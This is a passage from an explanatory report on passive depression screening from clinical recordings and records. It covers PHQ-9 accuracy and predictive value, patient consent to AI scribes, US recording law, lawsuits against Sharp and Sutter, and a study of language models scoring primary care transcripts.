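# Depression screening from passively collected clinical data: consent, stigma and the ethics of detection without asking

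## Depression screening with and without asking the patient

Passive depression screening uses software to look for signs of depression in data that a clinic collected for another purpose, without asking the patient any screening questions. Suppose a patient sees a family doctor about a sore knee. The doctor uses an ambient scribe, which is software that records the visit and drafts the clinical note. The patient and doctor talk about the stairs at home, the painkillers and a holiday the patient called off, but neither brings up the patient's mood. The scribe drafts a note about the knee. A second program scores the same recording for depression and sends the doctor a notice, or flag, that the patient is probably depressed.

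A depression flag could well be right. *The 'help' question doesn't help when screening for major depression* covers 724 patients who saw a general practitioner in 2004 and 2005 about a physical complaint, most often a musculoskeletal one. Of these patients, 11.3% had major depression at the time.

### Screening, case-finding and diagnosis

Brody and Hughes (2025), in *Depression Prevalence in Adolescents and Adults*, describe major depression as a common and treatable mood disorder with cognitive and physical symptoms that last at least two weeks. The standard American diagnostic manual, the DSM, lists nine symptoms: low mood, loss of interest or pleasure, changes in appetite or weight, disturbed sleep, restlessness or slowing, fatigue, feelings of worthlessness or guilt, poor concentration, and thoughts of death or suicide. A diagnosis requires at least five of these, including low mood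 or loss of interest, as well as distress or trouble functioning. Several of the nine also occur in people who are not depressed but sleep badly because of a painful knee.

Negeri, Levis and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 for screening to detect major depression*, define screening as giving a questionnaire with a preset cut-off to patients not otherwise identified as possibly depressed, then assessing those who score at or above the cut-off. Case-finding usually means testing people whom a clinician has some reason to suspect of having depression, such as a past episode or a long illness, though some writers use the term for confirming a case. A diagnosis is a clinician's judgment, after an interview, that the patient meets the criteria for depression and that nothing else explains the symptoms better.

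Screening and diagnosis can be confused in practice. In the trial *Improving the precision of depression diagnosis in general practice*, 17% of patients in the case-finding group received a depression diagnosis that a research interview did not confirm, compared with 7% under usual clinical assessment. The software at the knee visit does screening in the strict sense, because it scores every recorded visit whether or not anyone suspects depression. Its flag is a reason to assess the patient, not a diagnosis.

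### How ordinary screening works

Garcia, Hinton and colleagues (2022), in *Equitability of Depression Screening After Implementation of General Adult Screening*, followed six primary care practices in San Francisco that introduced yearly screening for adults. A medical assistant first gave patients the PHQ-2, aloud or on paper. Its two questions are about how often in the past two weeks the patient has had little interest or pleasure in things and has felt down or hopeless. Each answer scores from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"). Patients who screened positive then completed the PHQ-9, which has one question for each of the nine DSM symptoms of depression and a total score between 0 and 27. The clinician saw the result as an alert in the electronic record and could arrange follow-up, start medication or refer the patient. In 2019 the practices screened 32,848 people, and 2,069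 (6.3%) screened positive.

Levis, Sun, He and colleagues (2020), in *Accuracy of the PHQ-2 alone and in combination with the PHQ-9*, estimated that starting with the shorter PHQ-2 spares 57% of people the full PHQ-9. With cut-offs of 2 on the PHQ-2 and 10 on the PHQ-9, this two-step approach identified 82% of people with major depression. The PHQ-9 alone identified 86%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

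A PHQ-9 score of 10 or more usually counts as a positive screen. Judging any such threshold, or any software that detects depression, requires three measures. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the condition, which is what a doctor most wants to know when a patient is flagged.

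Negeri and colleagues pooled the studies that had checked the PHQ-9 against a semistructured interview, the kind closest to a real diagnostic assessment, and found that a cut-off of 10 gave a sensitivity and a specificity of 85% each. That sounds like a test that is right 85% of the time when it says "depressed", and it isn't. Take 1,000 patients of whom 100 are depressed. The form flags 85 of the 100. It also flags 15% of the other 900, which is 135 people. So 220 patients screen positive and 85 of them are depressed, a positive predictive value of 39%. In general:

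positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Negeri and colleagues calculated that the same form has a positive predictive value of 23% when prevalence, the share of the tested group who have the condition, is 5%, and 65% when prevalence is 25%. The same arithmetic applies to software that scores recordings. Any test has a lower positive predictive value when a clinic gives it to everyone, because prevalence is usually lower among all patients than among those already suspected of having the condition.

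The cut-off is a convention. Lowering it to 5 raises sensitivity to 98% but cuts specificity to 53%, while raising it to 15 cuts sensitivity to 52% and raises specificity to 96%. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* reports that the best-performing threshold in individual studies, many of them small, ranged from 3 to 18, with a median of 10. Negeri and colleagues see no clinical reason to prefer the threshold that maximizes combined sensitivity and specificity. The choice should depend on the consequences of missed cases and false alarms.

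The interview is the last step and the only one that can establish depression. The PHQ-9's measured sensitivity depends on the type of interview it is compared with. Against fully structured interviews, which lay interviewers can read from a script, it was 64% at the same cut-off. Much of the research on passive detection checks software against PHQ-9 scores without interviewing patients, so the software learns to predict how a patient would fill in the questionnaire.

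### Answering as disclosure

The PHQ-9 works only if the patient takes part. A patient who circles "nearly every day" beside the question about feeling like a failure knows they are disclosing this to the clinic. They can also decline the form, or understate the feeling by circling "several days".

Some patients refuse screening, but clinics seldom count refusals. In the San Francisco practices, patients could turn down the PHQ-2, but the record had no place to note a refusal, so it looked the same as a form the assistant had forgotten. A Dutch study of screening for anxiety, not depression, *Prevention of anxiety disorders in primary care*, did count refusals. The researchers offered 2,454 people a questionnaire; 861 refused outright, 1,169 never sent it back and 424 completed it.

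Some people answer screening questions inaccurately. Fox News, in *Mental health tests don't catch all troubled troops*, reported on US soldiers who answered the same questions twice after deployment, once under their names and once anonymously. Just over 4% met the criteria for depression or post-traumatic stress disorder on the named form, and 12% screened positive on the anonymous one. Because the figures combine the two conditions, we cannot tell from them how much depression alone went unreported. In the interview study *Perceived Facilitators of and Barriers to Implementation of a Decision Support Tool*, some adolescents admitted filling in depression screens inaccurately. Their pediatricians acted on a positive screen but did not take a negative one as reassurance.

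A low score does not always mean that a patient is concealing symptoms. *Assisting Screening of Adolescent Depression With Large Language Models as Symptom Detectors* describes patients admitted to hospital after suicide attempts who had scored low on the PHQ-9's self-harm question. This was probably because the question measures how many days the thoughts occurred, and theirs had been intense but brief. Evidence on suicide risk, which is distinct from depression, supports this. Kaiser Permanente Washington (2019), a health system, reported interviews with 26 patients who had attempted suicide within 60 days of denying thoughts of self-harm. Some had held back, but others had not been having such thoughts at the visit.

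### Three sources of passive data

Software can also screen without a form, using what the clinic already has, such as the sound of a patient's voice. A vocal biomarker is a measurable feature of speech, such as pitch or pausing, used as a sign of a health condition. For *Method Matters*, Vilenchik, Cwikel and colleagues (2025) recorded patients at an Israeli chronic pain clinic as they answered questions about the weather, their clothes and how they had got there. The researchers cut the recordings into ten-second pieces and measured pitch, loudness, and small irregularities in frequency (jitter) and amplitude (shimmer). The patients had signed consent forms for the study, so the collection was not passive. But none of the questions concerned mood, and software can take the same measurements from a conversation about knee pain.

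Software can also analyze a transcript of the conversation for what the patient mentions (poor sleep, a dropped hobby) and for habits of style, such as how often "I" occurs. Chen, Bedmutha and colleagues (2026), in *Depression Detection at the Point of Care*, applied this approach to recorded primary care visits. Tieleman, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue*, applied it to people's typed conversations with Ash, their company's mental health chatbot. People open that app to talk about how they feel, so these conversations are a poor substitute for a visit about something else.

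Screening can also use the notes and codes already in the medical record. This material is plentiful, and Tieleman and colleagues cite work that estimated PHQ-9 scores from clinicians' notes on 48,594 patients. But it is secondhand, containing what a clinician noticed and thought worth writing down. Diagnostic codes alone miss most cases. In *Assessing and predicting adolescent and early adulthood common mental disorders*, English general-practice records identified between 3.7% and 24.3% of the 17- and 18-year-olds whom a research interview classed as depressed, depending on which codes the researchers counted.

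Patients have more control over some sources of data than others. They choose their words, though not with a depression score in mind. Hardly anyone can control the jitter in their own voice. Other people control the medical record, though much of it began as something the patient said.

### The case for looking without asking

Proponents start from the depression that doctors miss. The figure they cite most comes from *Clinical diagnosis of depression in primary care* (Mitchell, Vaze and Rao, 2009), which pooled studies comparing general practitioners' unaided diagnoses with a research interview. Sensitivity was 50.1% and specificity 81.3%. For every 100 patients, at a depression rate of 21.9%, the doctors correctly identified 10 people with depression, missed 10 and wrongly identified 15. Detection is far worse in poorer countries. *Under detection of depression in primary care settings*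 found that clinicians detected no cases in four of twelve country-level reports and under 12% of cases in another five.

The 10 missed patients are a reason to give doctors some kind of help. The 15 false alarms get less attention, but they are a reason for caution about any tool that finds more cases by flagging more people. The depression rate in that calculation is also high. *The diagnostic accuracy of the Patient Health Questionnaire-2 (PHQ-2)* reports that 5% to 10% of primary care patients have major depression. At a rate of 10%, about 23% of the same doctors' positive diagnoses would be correct, compared with the 42% that Mitchell and colleagues calculated. Doctors also did better when researchers followed them over 3 to 12 months than on a single assessment, so a family doctor who misses depression at one visit may well catch it at a later one.

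A further argument for screening without asking is that clinics screen few patients, despite official recommendations. ODPHP's *Increase the proportion of primary care visits*, a US government tracking page, puts the share of primary care visits that included depression screening at 9.1% in 2019, against a target of 13.5%. That figure counts visits rather than people, so a patient who comes five times a year and fills in the form once adds four visits without screening. The San Francisco practices measured the share of eligible patients screened, and raised it from 40.5% in late 2017 to 88.8% in 2019 by retraining assistants, translating the forms and putting a reminder in the record. The gap in screening between English speakers and patients who preferred another language nearly disappeared over the same period. Low coverage is therefore partly a problem of organization, and a clinic can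 fix a fair amount of it while still asking patients.

Another complaint about questionnaires is that patients tire of them. Chen and colleagues argue that check-in questionnaires burden patients and take time and attention from the visit. *Helpful in Thinking Through the Question*, a study of how to redesign a questionnaire closely related to the PHQ-9, likewise describes low response rates and careless answers as general problems of health questionnaires. Tieleman and colleagues add that missing answers skew toward more depressed people, who tend to drop out of repeated questioning sooner. This is a strong objection to weekly monitoring through an app, but a weaker one to asking patients two questions once a year.

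Some clinic staff have another reason to dislike asking. *Improving treatment of depression in primary health care*, an account of a trial that struggled to enroll patients, reports that staff members called it unethical to ask people about their mental health when they had come for other care. Software would spare staff the awkwardness of asking, but it would still look into the mental health of people who came in about something else, which is what the staff objected to.

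Chen and colleagues also give patients' reluctance to disclose depression as a reason to look for it in data nobody had to volunteer. In a subgroup of 52 women studied by Vilenchik and colleagues, a single question asking them to rate their own depression from 1 to 10 classified 86% correctly, while voice alone did at most 15 percentage points better than chance. The comparison favors the question, because the researchers had picked women whose self-ratings were very low or very high. They also noted that these patients had no incentive to misstate how they felt. When patients have no such incentive, asking is easy and works well. Passive screening has most to add for patients who have a reason not to disclose their depression, but those patients may have deliberately chosen to keep it private.

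Several steps separate a conversation about a patient's knee from any consequence of depression screening for that patient. Someone gets permission to record the conversation, or fails to. The clinic either treats that permission as covering analysis for depression or asks the patient again. Software turns the recording into a score, with some rate of error. If the score produces a flag, a clinician has to do something about it, perhaps by raising a subject the patient had avoided. A trace of the flag may enter the medical record, where other people can read it. If the patient finds out, they may decide to say less at the next visit.

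## Permission to record a medical visit

At the knee visit, recording starts when the doctor opens an app on a phone. Abridge, the Pittsburgh company that makes one widely used AI scribe, advises clinicians to put the phone between themselves and the patient with nothing in the way, according to Sisson's San Diego Union-Tribune article *Does AI belong in the exam room?* Legal requirements vary by state, and clinics differ in what their doctors tell patients before recording.

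### From the microphone to the draft note

The microphone picks up everything audible in the room, including a spouse's voice and noise from the corridor. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (Kuhn, 2026) describes how this sound becomes a clinical note. The phone converts the microphone's signal into numbers thousands of times a second. Some products save a recording at this point, while others process the sound as it comes in. The phone then sends some or all of the data for processing, typically to the vendor's servers. Speech-recognition software converts the sound into a transcript and labels who said what. A language model generates a draft note from the transcript and a set of formatting instructions. The doctor corrects and signs the draft, and is responsible for its contents.

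Each stage works only from the previous stage's output, so mistakes carry forward. A doctor's question about trouble sleeping can appear in the note as the patient's complaint. Kuhn cites a study in which 70% of draft notes contained at least one error. In a simulated test of five products, about three-quarters of the errors were omissions, which are hard to catch because nothing on the page looks wrong.

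Retention periods for the audio vary. McDermott's *All about AI scribes*, a law firm's guide for health systems, notes that some institutions may want to keep recordings to train models or staff, check quality, or document aggressive behavior by patients. The recording also contains much more than the note. Doctors have traditionally left asides and off-the-record remarks out of the chart, as *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* points out, but a scribe captures them. The knee patient's canceled holiday is in the audio, though it would probably be left out of a note about the knee.

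AI scribes are now routine in much of American medicine. Abridge handles more than 100 million clinical conversations a year, and Cleveland Clinic used a rival product in more than 3.5 million patient encounters in its first year, according to PYMNTS's *As AI Listens In on Doctor Visits, States Are Writing the Rules* (2026).

Patients may not know that they are being recorded. *Disclosure Without Control* (Ashoo, 2026) compares two surveys. In June 2026, the Pew Research Center asked 3,488 US adults whether a health care provider had ever used AI in their care; 16% said yes and 46% did not know. In an American Medical Association (AMA) survey the same year, 81% of physicians reported using AI in their practices. The AMA's figure covers 17 uses of AI and includes doctors who were unsure which ones their practice had, so we cannot use the comparison to estimate how many recorded patients are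 unaware of the recording.

### How clinics ask

Sisson surveyed San Diego's health systems in late 2025. UC San Diego Health said it gets written consent once a year, plus spoken consent from everyone in the exam room at each visit. Kaiser Permanente said its care teams are supposed to ask patients and anyone accompanying them for permission. Rady Children's Hospital, which was running a small pilot, said its clinicians had to obtain consent. Scripps Health would not discuss whether it used a scribe. These are the systems' own accounts of their policies, which a hurried clinician may not follow.

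Abridge offers clinicians a sample script for requesting permission aloud. The clinician begins, "I will be using a tool that records our conversation," then explains that the tool helps with the clinical note, so the doctor can spend more time on the conversation and less on the computer, and ends by asking, "Is that okay with you?"

Other clinics rely on a sign. *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care* cites an evaluation at Kaiser Permanente in California, where fewer than 0.5% of patients refused when clinics used a standard procedure such as a sign or a verbal explanation. It also cites a study in which clinicians differed in how and when they told patients, and many did not know whether they needed consent. Their employers may not have decided either. PYMNTS reports that nearly half of the 3,151 physicians in a Doximity survey said their institution's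 AI policies were "still evolving".

Hospitals can also request permission in their paperwork. Ashoo, an emergency physician, reports in *The General Consent Trap* that hospital executives mostly plan to add a line about the scribe to the general intake form. Ashoo considers this a serious legal risk, especially in emergency departments. Patients who sign a stack of forms on arrival may well not remember a line about being recorded.

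Even when clinicians ask, they may be unable to explain what they are asking for. In *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* (2026), published jointly by American Community Media and The Markup, several Kaiser mental health clinicians said the consent process leaves out where the recordings go, how long they are kept and who can listen, and that Kaiser had not given clinicians this information. Ilana Marcucci-Morris, a social worker who chose not to use the recording tool, said managers recommended it to colleagues facing discipline over late notes. She is also a union steward who bargains with Kaiser, so her account is one side of a workplace dispute. Kaiser has said it reviewed and tested the tool carefully before introducing it.

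### Recording law in the United States

Federal law lets people record a conversation they are part of without telling anyone else, a minimum standard called one-party consent. States can be stricter, and some require everyone in the conversation to consent. New York is a one-party state, and CHCANYS's *Summary of Research Related to Use of Ambient Intelligence Tools* (2025) found no law there specifically on scribes. Under the state's eavesdropping law, the provider's own consent is generally enough, so a New York doctor could record the knee visit without mentioning it.

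Lists differ on how many states require everyone's consent to a recording. Becker's Hospital Review's *Ambient AI Lawsuit Highlights Importance of Patient Consent*, a sponsored article, counts 11, while other lists include up to about 16. Most of the difference comes from states that have one rule for in-person conversations and another for phone calls. The Reporters Committee's *Introduction to the Reporter's Recording Guide*, a legal guide for journalists, groups the states as follows.

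| States | In person | By phone |
|---|---|---|
| California, Delaware, Florida, Illinois, Maryland, Massachusetts, Michigan, Montana, New Hampshire, Pennsylvania, Washington | All parties | All parties |
| Missouri, Oregon | All parties | One party |
| Connecticut, Nevada | One party | All parties |
| Hawaii, Maine | All parties in especially private places, otherwise one | Generally one party |
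| Other states | One party | One party |

The first row alone contains 11 states. Counting every state with some kind of all-party rule gives 17, or 16 without one doubtful case. Michigan is doubtful because its rule may not apply to people who record their own conversations, and the state's supreme court has not addressed the question, according to Metaverse Law's *Two-Party Consent Requirements for Recording Calls*. Delaware has two conflicting statutes, as the Reporters Committee's *In-person conversations* explains. An older guide from the same organization, *Can We Tape*, counted 12 states by including Connecticut and Nevada and omitting Delaware.

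Whether a clinic needs everyone's consent to record a visit can depend on whether the visit is in person or by phone. By the Reporters Committee's grouping, 13 states require everyone's consent to record an ordinary in-person conversation. Hawaii and Maine also require it in especially private places, which seem likely to include exam rooms. For phone visits, 13 states require everyone's consent, but the list includes Connecticut and Nevada instead of Missouri and Oregon.

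Even in an all-party state, the patient may not have to say yes. According to the Reporters Committee, courts generally presume consent when people hear that someone is recording and keep talking. Metaverse Law describes similar case law in California, and in Montana notifying the other person is enough. A patient who hears "I'm recording this" and goes on to describe their knee problem may therefore have legally consented, but one who heard nothing about the recording has not.

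Consent to a recording can also depend on what the recording is for. *How Should We Think About Ambient Listening and Transcription Technologies’ Influences* (Gerke and Simon, 2025), a commentary in the AMA Journal of Ethics, describes the federal prosecution of a chiropractor whose patients had signed forms allowing recording for medical purposes. He used the recordings to coach other chiropractors in selling long courses of treatment, and a court convicted him under the Federal Wiretap Act.

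HIPAA, the main federal health privacy law, does not settle whether providers need permission to record a visit. It lets them use patient information for treatment, payment and running the clinic, and share it with a vendor under a written agreement. *Navigating AI in Mental Health Care and Psychotherapy* notes that HIPAA does not set a general consent requirement for scribes.

Louisiana and Rhode Island are not all-party states, but new laws in both require notice to patients that ordinary recording law did not. Louisiana requires a spoken disclosure before recording, according to PYMNTS. In June 2026 Rhode Island passed what JUCM's *States Adopt Varied AI Scribe Laws* calls the first state law aimed specifically at ambient scribes. The Rhode Island Legislature's *Law sponsored by Sen. Lauria, Rep. Tanzi requires disclosure of AI use* (2026) explains that providers must tell patients about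 the scribe and check the note for accuracy, and that patients can opt out. Nixon Peabody's *Rhode Island joins states regulating AI in healthcare* (2026) reports a stricter rule for therapy, where using AI in a recorded session requires written consent.

### The Sharp and Sutter lawsuits

In November 2025 Jose Saucedo sued Sharp HealthCare, a San Diego health system, in a California state court. Saucedo says a Sharp clinic recorded his July appointment without permission, and that he found out only by reading his notes. *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent* (De Marco, 2025) summarizes the complaint, which alleges that Sharp began using Abridge that April without telling patients or letting them decline. When Saucedo called, the clinic allegedly apologized, acknowledged the recording and said the file could stay on the vendor's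 servers for about a month.

The complaint also alleges that Abridge automatically inserted statements into charts that patients "were advised" of the recording and "consented", even where no such conversation had taken place. If that is true, the record a clinic would normally use to show that it had asked is not evidence of consent, because the statements appear whether or not anyone asked.

Saucedo's lawyers argue that capturing the audio and sending it outside the organization makes Sharp liable, even if no vendor employee listens to it, according to Fisher Phillips' *New Class Action Targets Healthcare AI Recordings* (2025). They are seeking damages, corrected records and an order stopping Sharp from using the tool without proper consent. They estimate that Sharp may have recorded more than 100,000 patients. California law allows $5,000 per violation, so one violation per patient would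 come to over $500 million, which gives hospitals a strong incentive to ask permission before recording. Sharp has declined to comment.

In April 2026 three patients filed a similar proposed class action, Washington v. Sutter Health, in federal court in California. They are suing Sutter Health and MemorialCare, another California system, but not Abridge. In Potter Handy's *Class Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026), their lawyers allege that the patients received no clear notice that software would record their visits, that the audio would leave the clinic, or that an outside company would process it. They also allege that staff outside the hospitals may have access to recordings to check quality and improve the model. They make these allegations "upon information and belief", a legal phrase for what the plaintiffs believe but have not yet proved.

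The California claims look stronger than the federal one. California requires everyone's consent to record a confidential conversation, and a medical visit is an obvious example. The Federal Wiretap Act requires only one party's consent, and a doctor who turned on the app presumably gave it. The federal act still prohibits recording for a criminal or wrongful purpose, even with consent, but the plaintiffs would have to show that drafting notes in this way is such a purpose.

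Feldesman's *Health Care Providers Face Lawsuit Over Use of AI Note-Taking Platform* (2026) described the Sutter case as in its early stages at the end of April. By early December 2026, neither case had a reported ruling on whether the recordings were lawful.

More lawsuits have followed, including one under Pennsylvania's wiretapping law, reported in *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office* (O'Brien, 2026). A parent has also sued Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio, saying that nobody mentioned the scribe and that Abridge used recordings to improve its products. The hospital strongly disputes the allegations, according to *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model* (Van Alstin, 2026). Ohio requires only one party to consent to a recording, but the clinician's consent does not protect a hospital from being sued.

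### A patient's request for the audio

In March 2026 Gail Renee Raphael had a video visit with a doctor at The Vancouver Clinic in Washington State. They discussed the doctor's failed attempts to find a rheumatologist, and at the end the doctor withdrew from Raphael's care. Raphael knew about the recording of the visit and asked a court to order the clinic to hand over a copy.

On August 7 the trial judge refused. Washington law gives patients a right to their recorded health information, except information that a provider compiled and uses solely for purposes such as administration. The judge found that helping a doctor write up a visit was an administrative purpose. Henry covers the decision for the AMA in *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*. The AMA had filed a brief supporting the clinic, which described the audio as temporary material, like dictation or handwritten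 notes, that contains none of the doctor's professional judgment.

The comparison is reasonable for the doctor's words, but the audio contains everything the patient said, not just what a doctor would choose to write down. The ruling also depends on the clinic using the recording only to prepare the note, a condition a clinic would not meet if it also scored the recording for depression. It is also one trial court's reading of one state's law. Under HIPAA, patients can obtain any record that a provider uses to make decisions about them, and McDermott says a scribe's recording or transcript may qualify, depending on how the clinic uses it.

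Access to the audio matters most when patient and clinic disagree about what was said. In a case like Saucedo's, the recording could show whether anyone asked for permission, if it started before the request. But the vendor may delete it within weeks, and if other courts follow the Washington judge, the patient may have no right to a copy before then. The AMA also wants to stop parties to a lawsuit from demanding such recordings as evidence.

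### What valid consent requires

A doctor can obey the recording statutes without obtaining informed consent. Ethically valid consent requires that the patient receive relevant information, understand it, be free to refuse, and have a real alternative. The legal doctrine of informed consent is narrower. It covers the significant risks of a proposed treatment, and a scribe that only drafts notes is not a treatment. Gerke and Simon conclude that the doctrine probably does not require doctors to tell patients about such a scribe, though doctors' ethical duty to do so is likely broader.

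Their commentary discusses a fictional patient, XY, who wants to ask a new doctor whether cannabis and psychedelic mushrooms are causing some symptoms. XY does not want that conversation recorded and declines the scribe on a form stating that refusing will not affect care. At the visit, a medical assistant remarks that "most patients consent". The doctor says the tool is now how the notes get written and asks if XY has a specific concern. XY feels awkward and agrees to be recorded. When asked later if there are any other questions, XY says no.

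Abridge's script tells patients that the doctor is recording and why, but it leaves out other things they need to know: that an outside company processes the audio, how long that company keeps it, who can listen, and that they can decline without losing anything. Kuhn writes that patients may reasonably want to know whether anyone keeps the recording, who has access to it and whether they can decline without compromising their care. The Sutter plaintiffs say they did not know about the recording, the transfer or the outside processing, and the script would have told them only about the recording.

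The script also does not check whether the patient has understood. Someone who hears "a tool that records" may picture a dictaphone that stays in the doctor's drawer. The doctor can correct that impression only if they know where the audio goes, and the Kaiser clinicians said they could not find out. Gerke and Simon suggest showing patients a short video about the scribe, its risks and the hospital's safeguards, with staff on hand to answer questions.

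Making the choice free is harder. "I will be using" presents the recording as decided, so a patient who minds has to say so to the person about to treat them. Gerke and Simon note that patients may agree for fear that the doctor will think them difficult, and that the pressure is greater for people with low health literacy or from cultures that value deference to authority. This makes Kaiser's refusal rate of under 0.5% hard to interpret. Perhaps hardly anyone minds, but XY would also be counted as a patient who consented.

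Patients have a real alternative to being recorded if the doctor can write the note another way and the visit goes just as well. XY's form promised this, but the clinic had made no plan for it, and the assistant did not know what would happen if XY refused. Where employers set caseloads assuming that everyone uses a scribe, a doctor may have little time to type. Some patients also cannot go elsewhere because of their insurance or a lack of transport. Gerke and Simon recommend that clinics set up other ways to document visits for patients who decline, and monitor how well those work.

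Clinics have decent reasons to keep the request short. Most patients want to talk about the problem they came in for, and a five-minute explanation would use up time the scribe is meant to save. Patients may also benefit from a doctor who looks at them instead of a screen. In a study of 263 clinicians, burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe, according to Becker's Hospital Review. If the vendor uses the audio only for the note and then deletes it, Abridge's script needs perhaps two more sentences, one saying that an outside company processes the recording and deletes it after a month, and one saying that the doctor will happily type the note if the patient prefers. The clinic would also have to make sure both statements are true, which takes more work than adding them.

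Recordings often capture people other than the patient. In all-party consent states, a husband who comes along must also consent, and McDermott advises clinics to ask everyone in the room. Intensive care clinicians in *Clinician Perspectives on Ambient AI Scribes in the Intensive Care Unit* worried about how to ask when colleagues and relatives come and go mid-conversation. Patients may also mention absent people, such as a sister who drinks, whose consent the clinic cannot ask for.

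A lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, told Sisson that clinics should ask for consent to recording separately from other paperwork, ask more than once, and let patients withdraw their consent. Most scribes have an off switch, so a doctor can stop recording as soon as the patient asks, but the clinic then has to decide whether to keep the audio already recorded.

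## How a recording becomes a depression score, and how often it is wrong

After the doctor records the knee visit, a depression program can use the audio or the scribe's transcript. Either way, it has to find the patient's speech, turn it into a score and compare the score with a cut-off. Each step can introduce errors.

### From audio to flag

The program first separates the speakers, a step called diarization. It groups stretches of speech that seem to come from the same voice, then works out which voice is the patient's. If it makes a mistake, the doctor's or a spouse's words can affect the patient's score. Karlin, Henry and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Phenotyping for Detecting Depression Severity in a Large Payor-Provider System*, tested depression software on phone calls between a health insurer's members and its case managers. Errors in separating the speakers carried over into later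 steps, even though a phone call usually involves only two people.

Programs then analyze the words in the transcript, the sound, or both. *A systematic review on automated clinical depression diagnosis* (Mao, Wu and Chen, 2023) traces the old idea that depression is audible to the psychiatrist Emil Kraepelin, who described depressed patients' voices as lower, quieter, slower and more hesitant. Later researchers measured such features one at a time and found, for example, that volume falls as depression deepens. Newer programs often replace these hand-picked measurements with a neural network that finds its own patterns in the raw sound, which makes it hard to explain why a particular patient scored high.

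Developers train the model on recordings of people who also filled in the PHQ-9, adjusting it until its outputs track those people's questionnaire scores. The trained model then produces a score for each new recording. It may split a long recording into 30-second segments and average their scores.

Someone then has to choose the score at which the doctor gets a flag. Kintsugi, a California company that developed voice software for detecting depression, used two cut-offs on a scale from 0 to 1. A score above 0.5631 produced the result "Signs of Depression Detected" and a score below 0.4449 produced "Signs of Depression Not Detected" (Mazur, Costantino, Tom and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluation of an AI-Based Voice Biomarker Tool*). For anything in between, the software recommended further evaluation. A knee patient who scored 0.57 would get a flag and one who scored 0.56 would not, though they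 hardly differ.

### A test on ordinary primary care visits

The study by Chen and colleagues is the closest to the knee visit. They used recordings made between 2002 and 2006 at 12 community clinics in the Puget Sound region of Washington State, for a trial of communication training for doctors. Of 1,282 recordings, they kept the 1,108 that had usable audio and a completed PHQ-9. They counted the 253 patients (22.8%) who scored 10 or more as depressed.

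Speech-recognition software transcribed the visits and separated the speakers. The researchers then compared four models.

| Model | Method | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | Language model with further training on the transcripts | 0.664 | 75.6% | 55.4% | 34.8% |
| Sentence-BERT | Converts passages into numbers that represent their meaning, then applies a simple statistical classifier | 0.740 | 72.7% | 66.9% | 42.1% |
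| LIWC | Counts words in categories such as sadness and "I", then applies the same kind of classifier | 0.742 | 68.4% | 70.2% | 44.5% |
| GPT-OSS | General-purpose language model with no training on the transcripts | 0.774 | 73.9% | 66.9% | 39.8% |

The specificities follow from the sensitivity and the balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) that Chen and colleagues report.

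AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a model ranks patients, regardless of the cut-off. It is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen depressed patient a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who is not depressed. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The best model, GPT-OSS, scored 0.774, so it would rank about 77 of 100 such pairs correctly. But doctors assess patients individually, and to judge how likely a flagged patient is to be depressed, they also need to know the cut-off and the prevalence of depression.

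Anyone can download GPT-OSS, an OpenAI model, so the researchers could run it on their own computers without sending the transcripts to an outside company. They told it to act as an experienced psychiatrist and return a number from 0 (low risk of depression) to 1 (high risk). They gave it no examples of depressed patients to learn from.

Some of the signal appeared very early in the visit. GPT-OSS reached an AUROC of 0.675 from only the patient's first 128 tokens (roughly 100 words). The researchers suggest that software could alert a doctor in time to steer the visit toward a formal assessment. But at that AUROC, the model would rank about one pair of patients in three in the wrong order, and the alert might come while the knee patient is still describing the knee problem.

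The clinicians' words were as informative as the patients'. GPT-OSS had an AUROC of 0.743 with only the clinicians' side of the conversation and 0.736 with only the patients' side. In visits with depressed patients, clinicians said "I" slightly more often (5.8% of their words, versus 5.5%), mentioned alcohol and drugs more, and used fewer numbers. Chen and colleagues think that clinicians may unconsciously adapt their speech to a depressed patient's.

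The software may instead be detecting the doctor's suspicion, since a doctor who already knows or suspects that a patient is depressed will ask different questions. In the word-counting model, words about mental health were among the strongest signs of depression. The researchers do not describe removing conversation about depression or the PHQ-9 from the transcripts, and they do not report separate results for patients whose depression the doctor had missed. Some of the patients the software identified may therefore have been discussing their depression with the doctor. Passive screening is supposed to help the patients whom doctors miss, and we cannot tell from this study how many of them it would find.

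Compared with the manual transcripts available for 92 visits, the automatic transcripts had a word error rate of 45.2%, meaning that wrong, missing and added words came to nearly half the number of words in the manual version. The researchers think the true rate was lower, partly because the manual transcripts contained placeholders for names and notes about noises. Better microphones and newer speech recognition would probably improve the software's results, and a newer language model might too. The team tried only one prompt with one general-purpose model, released in August 2025. On the other hand, the visits took place more than 20 years ago, and doctors and patients may talk differently now.

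For GPT-OSS, the researchers picked the cut-off that gave the best combination of sensitivity and positive predictive value on the 1,108 visits, then reported its performance on the same visits. A clinic would have to choose its cut-off before knowing its patients' PHQ-9 scores, so it would probably do somewhat worse. The AUROC is unaffected because it does not depend on a cut-off.

### What the errors mean for 1,000 visits

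Suppose a clinic runs GPT-OSS on 1,000 visits, and 22.8% of the patients are depressed, as in the study. The software flags 168 of the 228 depressed patients and misses 60. It also flags 255 of the 772 patients who are not depressed. That makes 423 flagged patients, or 42% of the total, and about 40% of those flags are correct.

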